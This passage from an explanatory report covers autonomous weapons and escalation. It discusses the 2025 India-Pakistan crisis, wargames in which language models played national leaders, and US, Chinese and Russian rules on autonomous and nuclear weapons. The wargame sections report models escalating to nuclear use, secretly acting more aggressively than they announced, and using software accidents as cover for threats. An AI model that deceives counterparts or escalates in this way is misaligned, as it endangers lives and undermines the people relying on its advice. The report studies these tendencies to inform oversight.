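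A rumour also spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. India denied it, and the Stimson Center found almost no evidence for it. But if Pakistan's leaders had believed the rumour that night, they would have wrongly thought India had broken an agreement.

### A hotline and a go-between

India and Pakistan have a hotline between their heads of military operations. India says it used the line on 7 May to tell Pakistan that it was attacking only militant sites and would stop if Pakistan did not retaliate. The message did not prevent the next three days of fighting.

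On 8 May US Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after the US government received alarming intelligence that it has not made public, Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently persuaded Pakistan to agree to seek a ceasefire.

According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave parliament, the Pakistani officer tried the hotline at 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May. His Indian counterpart did not take the call, officially because he was in meetings. Pakistan asked again through its mission in New Delhi shortly after noon. The two officers spoke at 1:15 p.m., and at 3:30 p.m. they agreed on a ceasefire to start at 5 p.m.

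Those hours could have gone worse. Early that morning Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said none had been scheduled. A government trying to interpret the first report would have badly needed to reach someone by telephone.

Pakistan welcomes outside involvement in the Kashmir dispute and India rejects it, so each has reason to describe American mediation in its own way. Pakistan thanked Washington, while India says the two militaries settled the ceasefire between themselves. The two accounts are more compatible than either government admits. An Indian journalist close to Modi's government reported that when Rubio told India's foreign minister Pakistan was willing to stop, the minister insisted on receiving the offer through the hotline. If so, Washington conveyed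 the offer and the two militaries then agreed on the ceasefire.

The hotline had also worked at 9:15 a.m., but India was not yet ready to talk. McClafferty's interviewees thought the hotline's usefulness depended on whether political leaders wanted the fighting to end. They also saw a risk in relying on Washington, which had gone from detachment to urgent mediation within about a day.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

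Most of this evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft. In the MIT News interview, Lin-Greenberg treated the effect of greater autonomy as unresolved.

His main argument should also apply to the loss of an autonomous weapon. Neither an autonomous boat nor a remotely controlled one has a crew aboard, so the owner should be no angrier about losing the first than the second. Losing cheap autonomous boats might even cause less concern, at least until a navy had lost enough of them to affect its plans.

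An autonomous weapon, however, might attack before it is lost. The drone in the wargames was unarmed, and the drones lost in 2015, 2019 and 2023 did not shoot back. If the American drone over the Black Sea had been armed, with software that allowed it to defend itself, and had killed the Russian pilot, Russia would have lost a man as well as an aircraft. The same research suggests that Russia would then have responded much more strongly. The United States would also have had to explain a death that no American had decided to cause.

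A government must also be able to call off its drone attacks. India and Pakistan allowed an hour and a half between agreeing on the ceasefire and starting it. That is enough time to recall a drone with a working radio link, but it may not be enough to stop a weapon that is searching for targets while out of contact. In Leys's scenario, a submersible operating this way sinks a cruiser during a ceasefire.

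India may already have used autonomous weapons in May 2025. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes the radar-homing Harpy and the Harop as capable of autonomous strikes. In the Stimson Center's account, Pakistani complaints were about India's aggression and the places it hit, not about whether a person had chosen each radar. Perhaps autonomy made no difference to Pakistan's reaction. It is also possible that Pakistan didn't know how much the operators controlled, or that autonomy drew no complaints because a weapon that attacks only radars is unlikely to hit a target that shocks anyone.

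Research on public attitudes helps little here. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used scenarios with "terrorist" targets. Support for using such a weapon also doesn't show how people would react to being attacked by one. Lin-Greenberg's method could test that reaction by telling every team that a rival's drone had killed an American crew, but telling only some that the drone's software had chosen the target.

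## What happened when people and AI models played out such crises?

The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames lost an unarmed aircraft. In other wargames, both sides have had autonomous weapons, and since 2024 researchers have also used AI models in place of human players.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and umpires, scripts or software determine the results. It can reveal moves that planners hadn't considered, and the players can explain their choices. A single game can't show how likely an outcome is, because other players might have chosen differently. Researchers can learn more by giving several groups the same crisis and changing one fact, as Lin-Greenberg did.

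### Who decides and who is aboard

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a paper from the American research organisation RAND co-written by Burgess Laird, describes one such game. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounted the moves later that year.

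China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. China had not modernised its carriers enough for the loss to matter much. China then only watched as American and Japanese ships, with their missile defences set to full autonomy, held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

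China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered and saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then escalated by using submarines and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese players decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.

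China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the ships' defences, and the allies suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But in the Sasakawa account, the clearest misunderstanding came from a slow move, the one-ship blockade. The Americans had time to ask what it meant, but nobody could see the AI's reasons for it. The decision to sink the submarine also seems to have been a human one. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but the losses added up until the allies were willing to kill. This fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that restraint weakens when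 a rival keeps destroying uncrewed craft.

RAND expects escalation to be less likely when people make the decisions and machines face most of the danger. It expects escalation to be more likely when machines make the decisions and people are aboard the ships, because the machines may act in ways nobody foresaw and any losses will include lives. In the game, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The reasoning is plausible, but one game can't establish the rule, especially since the sides differed in many other ways.

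The safer arrangement also put the allies at a disadvantage. Their caution let China choose when to escalate, and they spent most of the game reacting. A commander in that position has a reason to give the machines more freedom, even if both sides would be safer with people in charge.

Players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. A side that sets its ship's defences to fire automatically signals that nobody will hesitate if a rival attacks. China's inaction during the exercise might mean that the signal worked, or that its players didn't find it important. In a real crisis, Beijing would have to take the allies' word for the setting, since an observer can't easily check it. RAND thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

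### Rules that players expected to drop

In 2023 CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution used a game to test agreed rules for uncrewed systems. A participant described it in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project. The game was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire exercises in the disputed Spratly Islands. The United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides had deployed many autonomous systems. The players, who included current and former American officials, senior officers and experts from AI companies, split into groups and imagined how the crisis would unfold if different confidence-building measures (CBMs) were already in place.

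Thomas Shugart, who led the project, had drafted options ranging from a one-sided American promise to a wider agreement with China, under which each side would warn the other if it lost control of a machine. Shugart reports that such exercises suggest confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full crisis. Each side might want to use its uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" of escalation short of killing anyone, and rules against the craft harassing each other would hinder that.

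CNAS allowed for this in its proposals. Either side could declare its uncrewed systems exempt at any time, except from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This is realistic about how governments behave, but a rival that received such a declaration during a crisis might take it as a warning of an attack.

The players still concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules, even if China refused to or broke them. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), Shugart gave three reasons:

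- The United States would give up little, because it would probably program its machines to behave that way anyway.
- A public declaration would let Washington and its partners set the terms of the debate and put pressure on Beijing.
- Predictable American machines would not add to the confusion, just as a careful driver has fewer accidents even on a road with reckless ones.

The last reason seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on Chinese cooperation. The first reason implies that the rules would change little about what American machines do. The rules could still help if Chinese captains knew about them and believed them, but the game was a poor test of that, since Founders Pledge lists no Chinese officials among the participants. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what experts on the American side expect than of how the rules would work.

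### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

Leaders might act more rashly if they know that a rival relies on AI, or if they can't tell how much it does. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that tested this in early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, advised a fictional country, Green. Green's ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups with the same briefing, except that only one group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities.

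CSIS had scripted Purple's moves to become more aggressive in each of three rounds. The first round was a crisis, in which each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing up to 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. In the last round, it attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

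In the first round, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices. No player relied on military options alone. The players who knew about Purple's AI mostly discussed how to get clear messages to Purple's human leaders. CSIS concluded that AI had no observable effect on strategy, contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The result is some evidence against the fear that merely facing a rival with AI makes leaders rash, but a study of 29 players could detect only a very large effect. If the groups were about equal in size, their answers to a yes-or-no choice would have had to differ by roughly 50 percentage points, such as 25 per cent against 75, for the usual test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used 580 players to study how cyber weapons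 affect nuclear crises.

The games did not test whether machine speed or malfunctions cause escalation. Purple's AI appeared only in an intelligence estimate, so it could not misidentify a ship or react to Green's moves. CSIS is right that many predictions about AI and escalation had never been tested, but a flash war was impossible in its own games because Purple followed a script.

The players' discussions were less reassuring than the statistics. Those who didn't know how Purple used AI favoured more diplomacy, but they also wanted more surveillance to find out. Some worried that the surveillance would undermine their attempts to calm the crisis. Players in the other group worried that Purple's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance for preparation for war.

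CSIS replies that software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare and extra surveillance is common. A captain who starts from a low estimate of attack reasons the same way. This reasoning offers less protection if someone has adjusted the software to miss fewer attacks, as a frightened government might. CSIS itself expects that not knowing a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once the two sides are fighting.

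### The same crisis for experts and models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to instructions. A government can use one as a decision-support system, and researchers can have one play a country's leader. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, was an early test of how they behave as leaders. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack.

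The researchers tested Claude 2.0, Llama 2-Chat and three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. Much more capable models have since replaced all five.

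Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and models the same crisis in separate games. In the scenario, set in 2026, small Chinese militia vessels surround an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Each team recommends a response to the US president and sets the rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then kills some of the Chinese militia, and the team must plan for China's reaction. This is close to the case that Lin-Greenberg's games left out, except that the players here are on the side that owns the weapon.

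In the June 2024 version of the study, 107 experts played in 21 teams, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams of six in sets of 80 games. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. Before the weapon killed anyone, the models were more likely to escalate than the experts. GPT-3.5 was more likely to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 was more likely to use it only for automated targeting. After the weapon had killed people, there was no clear pattern.

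The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, both models showed less restraint. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per hundred. GPT-4 didn't fire more often, but it chose the two options for holding fire less often. An officer could defend these choices because avoiding escalation came last, but a president who had asked for restraint might be surprised by them.

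The models were also poor at simulating group discussion. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results. Kennedy's advisers argued for hours over the lost U-2, which gave him time to put off the reprisal. If a model simulates such a meeting without the disagreement, it gives a leader a recommendation that looks better tested than it is.

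The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no clear effect on the human teams' decisions, though accuracy may have had a small one. China's posture did affect their decisions. As in the CSIS game, experienced people paid more attention to what the rival wanted than to the quality of the machines. With only 21 teams, however, this study could also have missed a moderate effect.

### Can users make a model less aggressive?

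In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued that users could control much of this escalation. American national security agencies already use versions of publicly available models, and Elbaum and Panter thought it more useful to show the agencies how to control escalation than to warn them against using the models. They repeated the neutral scenario from the 2024 simulations using Mistral-7B, expecting this small model with little safety training to be hard to restrain.

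Each action in the simulations had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter tried lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
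| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the score by 8 per cent. The model took about six nuclear actions in ten games without any changes, and none when it was instructed to think about de-escalation.

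Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their results show that some of the escalation found in 2024 came from default settings that any user could change. But even with the best instruction, tension rose over the 14 days, and the experiment covered only one small model. The method also relies on a user who wants restraint, and an officer who expects an attack could just as easily add 50 words about the dangers of waiting.

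A lower escalation score also doesn't mean the advice is good. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the simulation did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would get an excellent score. Later games with stronger models showed how a restrained player could lose to a more aggressive one.

### Restraint until the deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne explains that he wanted to know both what the models chose and why.

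On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The first figure may be too high, because it seems to count every game that reached 450 or more on Payne's scale. That would include any game in which a model threatened a strategic attack, which ranks at 850, without firing anything. Even so, the models usually discussed the first use of a nuclear weapon as one more way to put pressure on an opponent, and did not treat it as unthinkable.

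GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak on the scale was 175 in games without a deadline, little more than nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with one. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines had made no difference to whether it won, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of its six losses including all four games without a deadline.

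Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the stakes in those scenarios could explain part of the change. The deadline is still a plausible cause, because it meant that restraint led to certain defeat. In the earlier model of striking first, this is like raising the chance of being attacked to nearly 100 per cent, which removes any advantage of waiting. The deadlines limited the number of turns without giving the models less time to think, so they show what happens when a player is about to lose, which is a different danger from machine speed.

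In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it would not respond forcefully and kept escalating despite its restraint. In deadline games, the same reputation misled them. In one, Claude was close to winning a turn before the deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then won with a strategic nuclear threat. A rival that had watched an autonomous fleet on peacetime patrols could make the same mistake if the fleet's orders changed once its owner was losing.

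In one game of a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time a model did so deliberately. In another game of the same scenario, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. Both games involved Schelling's reciprocal fear, so that fear alone did not determine the result.

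### Accidents, bluffs and concessions

In Payne's games, the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the move was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Payne wanted to see whether models could explain them and whether opponents could recognise them.

Payne's examples instead show models using their accidents to gain an advantage. Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would see both as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 thought one of its accidents had opened a "madman" window, in which the opponent would believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A government could reason the same way, but in 1967 President Johnson used the hotline to explain an alarming movement of aircraft before Moscow could misread it. A leader who relied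 on a model's advice might miss the chance to explain an accident.

Accidents also caused GPT-5.2's two most extreme outcomes. Each time, it had chosen a severe but limited option, and the software changed that choice to all-out nuclear war. In one case it had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Its restraint in choosing targets was real, but it had already escalated so far that one error was enough to undo that restraint.

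The models' announcements were a poor guide to their actions. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had said 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents had the record of this behaviour but did not adapt to it. Honesty in routine situations may therefore be weak evidence of how a player will behave when more is at stake, which is a problem for confidence-building measures that rely on years of safe encounters to build trust.

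Threats also rarely worked in Payne's games. The opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, ended the Cuban missile crisis with concessions on both sides.

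Payne also argues that credible signals can speed up a war, citing a game in which two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as credible and finished in seven turns. The evidence is thin, because two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other and their game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could easily come from the models or the scenarios.

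### How much the design decided

The four studies of language models differ in ways that affect their results.

| Study | Models | Starting point | Measure of escalation | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Claude 2.0, Llama 2-Chat, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base | Neutral, an invasion or a cyberattack | Points for each action | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Standoff near Taiwan | How often teams chose each action | 107 |
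| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | Neutral | Points for each action | None |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Nuclear crisis | Highest level reached | None |

Some of the aggression in Payne's games probably came from the briefings. Claude explained several attacks by citing the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that acted unpredictably in that role was partly following its instructions. Every game also had a winner, whereas real leaders can accept a draw, and in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis both leaders could claim to have gained something.

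The briefings can't explain all of the escalation, however, because models in the 2024 simulations escalated even when they started from a neutral situation with no crisis. But they were responding to daily summaries of events written by a separate language model. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" as one way such games can fail. When models decide both what a country attempts and what happens next, an alarming summary of a minor clash can make the next move more aggressive, even though no player has decided to escalate.

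The lack of human players matters most for Payne's results, which can't show that people would have been more restrained in the same game, with the same briefings and no real cities at risk. People escalate in wargames too. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* found that most players felt a "natural pull to escalate" when a war threatened to spread, although they expected to gain little from escalating. Only the 2024 comparison had experts and models play the same crisis. It found that the models agreed with the experts in some respects and were more aggressive in others, but those models are now too old to settle how current ones compare with people.

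Newer work has focused on how easily models' answers change. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that models can make different decisions when someone rewords the instructions or reruns the same simulation. The benchmark therefore repeats its questions with the answers in a different order and with small changes to the framing. CSIS helped develop the benchmark, which Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presented on 3 December.

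In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allies who consult the same model about the same crisis in different languages could therefore get different advice without knowing why.

League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. Their War on the Rocks article, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, mentions biases from a model's design or training data, sensitivity to instructions, and unreliable accounts of its own reasoning. Those unreliable accounts are a problem for Payne's method, which relies on what the models wrote about their motives. League and Dawson also say that researchers should compare AI players with fallible human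 players, not with a perfect one.

Models can play far more games than people can, but a hundred games with one model are more like a hundred games with the same person than games with a hundred different leaders. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would capture how weird people are, even if it could imitate human decisions.

Matlin argues that no wargame run with language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. The existing studies are better suited to finding faults than to prediction, since one game can reveal a dangerous tendency that even many calm games can't rule out. For example, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games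 without a deadline would have concluded that its main fault was too much restraint.

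## What do today's rules require, and what do they allow in war?

Hardly any rules for uncrewed forces exist in late 2026, although players in the 2023 CNAS game could assume that such rules were already in place. An armed uncrewed boat in a disputed strait is subject mainly to its own government's orders and the general law of war. Neither would prevent an admiral from letting it attack enemy warships on its own once a war had begun. Rival navies share some safety rules, but they wrote them for ships with crews.

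### What the American directive requires

If the admiral is American, Directive 3000.09 applies. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

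The directive sets a procedure for acquiring autonomous weapons and does not ban them. It does not require a person to approve each shot. An officer can also exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target before switching the weapon on.

Pentagon officials have made the directive sound stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is wrong if it means that a person approves each attack, and it rules out very little if it means only that a person activates the weapon. Under either reading, a Chinese officer trying to predict what an American boat will do can't learn much from the statement.

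The Department of Defense requires three officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The department gives these officials a list of points to verify, including realistic testing, a legal review and controls that operators can understand.

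They also have to verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. In Leys's fictional war, this rule might have prevented an American submersible from sinking a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire, but only if the commander had set a time limit of less than about two weeks.

No item on the list covers how a rival might interpret the weapon's behaviour. The reviewers can still raise the question, and the policy chief has good reason to. But a weapon could pass every check, hit only what its commander intended, and still lead a rival to believe that a larger attack was coming.

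The directive also allows for some mistakes. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not as avoiding all risk by never firing. This is a sensible standard for a weapon, but officials may accept more risk when the mission is to win a war than when it is to patrol a strait.

### Exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons don't need the three officials' approval. One exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, as long as an operator supervises and can intervene. A weapon that lets an uncrewed boat fire at another boat to protect itself or its neighbours could therefore skip the senior review, although it would still go through ordinary testing and legal checks. A similar exemption for crewed ships and bases applies only to attacks too fast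 or too numerous for people to handle, but the one for uncrewed vessels has no such limit. Two groups of boats with defences like these, facing each other at close range, could produce the flash war that Altmann and Sauer describe.

The directive does not apply to mines, so it may not cover Hammerhead, the smart mine that launches a homing torpedo. That depends on how the Pentagon classifies the weapon.

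For weapons that do need a senior review, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under a waiver, the requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply, but the reviewing officials no longer have to check that they have been met.

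Congress has added a little oversight. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (from AGORA, an archive of AI laws) requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. In a war as short as the one between India and Pakistan in 2025, Congress might not learn of a waiver until almost four weeks after the ceasefire.

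However, an admiral may not need a waiver. The directive allows weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If reviewers approved both modes in peacetime, the admiral can switch to the autonomous one when the radio fails, provided that the rules of engagement allow it and the weapon stays within its approved use. This seems a more likely route to wartime autonomy than an emergency request to the deputy secretary, and it would be even harder for outsiders to notice.

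Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must also verify that the military can reprogram it quickly to correct faults. A fleet that couldn't be corrected would be more dangerous, but the same capability lets a navy change how its fleet behaves during a crisis. Substantial changes to the algorithms or targets that go beyond the original approval need a new review. Smaller changes don't, even if they would matter to a rival captain who had learned how the boats behaved before the change.

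### An update due in September 2026

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue another update, which made it due by 3 September. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement in *Winning by the Rules*, which suggests that the Pentagon had either missed the deadline or kept the review.

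President Trump's memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI systems are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It calls for a classified annex, so rivals won't be able to read all of the American policy.

Wood and Hamilton argue that testing is the main difficulty, and that cutting bureaucracy can't remove it. Retraining a model on new battlefield data can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. In a long war, a navy would often have to choose between older, tested software and newer, untested software.

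The Pentagon can also weaken its safeguards without changing the directive. Its latest budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that oversees operational testing, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Senate Armed Services Committee moved the other way in its draft of the 2027 defence act, which it completed on 10 June. The draft endorses wider use of autonomous weapons but would write the existing review into law. It would also require:

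- ways for operators to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central collection of failures and near misses

These records could help a government explain a mistaken shot if the boat that fired it survives or has already transmitted them. The committee draft has no legal force, but if Congress enacted it, the Pentagon could no longer abolish the review by itself.

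### What China and Russia have promised

Like Western analysts, China's government has warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and the "escalation of conflicts". The warning appears in a 2021 position paper quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

China has proposed narrow limits. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, no person intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn to exceed what people expect of it. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. An autonomous boat that chose its own targets would therefore be acceptable if its operators could call it off, which most navies would want to be able to do anyway.

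Russia has argued in the same talks that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. That position leaves Russia free to describe almost any arrangement as human control.

Neither China nor Russia seems to have published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09. The American exemptions and waivers are easy to criticise partly because they are public. A Chinese or Russian commander may have stricter secret orders or none at all, and an American captain would have to plan for both possibilities.

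### Safety rules for ships with crews

The United States and China have three agreements on encounters at sea and in the air. A 2014 memorandum covers ships and aircraft, and a 2015 supplement covers encounters between aircraft. Both countries' navies, along with others around the western Pacific, also adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. All three agreements are voluntary and meant for navies at peace.

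Shugart finds that the 2014 memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships, and that the sea code excludes them too. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is an example of how a definition can do this. It requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, and an armed boat with nobody aboard has no crew.

The detailed rules are also designed for craft with people aboard. Under the 2014 memorandum, commanders should avoid shining lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but there is no guidance on blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras or jamming its control link. Either could make the boat behave strangely, and its owner might take the interference as the start of an attack. The radio procedures may also fail, because an uncrewed craft may lack the equipment to talk on the usual frequencies. Shugart considers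 the rules for avoiding collisions in the air ambiguous when one aircraft is uncrewed, and says they give little guidance when both are.

The United States and China have already argued over the status of an uncrewed craft. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the American ship that had launched it was nearby. Washington called the drone a sovereign vessel and demanded it back. Beijing said its sailors had removed an unidentified object that might endanger shipping, and returned it after five days. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but that helps only if both agree that a drone is a vessel. The drone was unarmed and collecting ocean data, so neither government had much reason to hurry, but the loss of an armed boat would have been more urgent.

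### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, with no inspections or procedure for complaints. It makes no exception for wartime.

The agreement covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. In 1980, a faulty chip caused a false warning of thousands of Soviet missiles. If a president had ordered retaliation because of that warning, a human would still have made the decision. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as calling AI "integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large amounts of data. That use is consistent with the 2024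 statement, and it may make a false alarm less likely if the software compares sensors as NORAD's staff did. But a leader could also approve a launch after AI had shaped most of what the leader knew.

American rules on this point have changed quickly. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026, the White House cancelled this published ban with one sentence rescinding the memorandum "and associated guidance". The replacement policy or the classified annex may contain a similar ban.

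The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The omission matters because an AI targeting system could offer the president only a few options, all of them large strikes.

The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty limiting their largest nuclear weapons either, since New START expired in early 2026. Although the treaty was legally binding and provided for inspections, Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

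### The channel that Trump and Xi announced

Before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of national security incidents involving AI.

The two governments then described the result differently, in statements Lonergan quotes. Beijing said that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that people must keep AI under control. Washington was more specific. It announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange in that dialogue due by November 2026.

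The wording leaves it unclear whether the channel would cover a lost boat. A small boat with a faulty target classifier is hardly superintelligence, but it could be a national security incident involving AI. Washington and Beijing would also need to know that AI was involved before they used the channel, and they may not know that in the first hours after a shooting. A naval officer who waits to establish that software fired the shot could lose the time when an explanation would help most.

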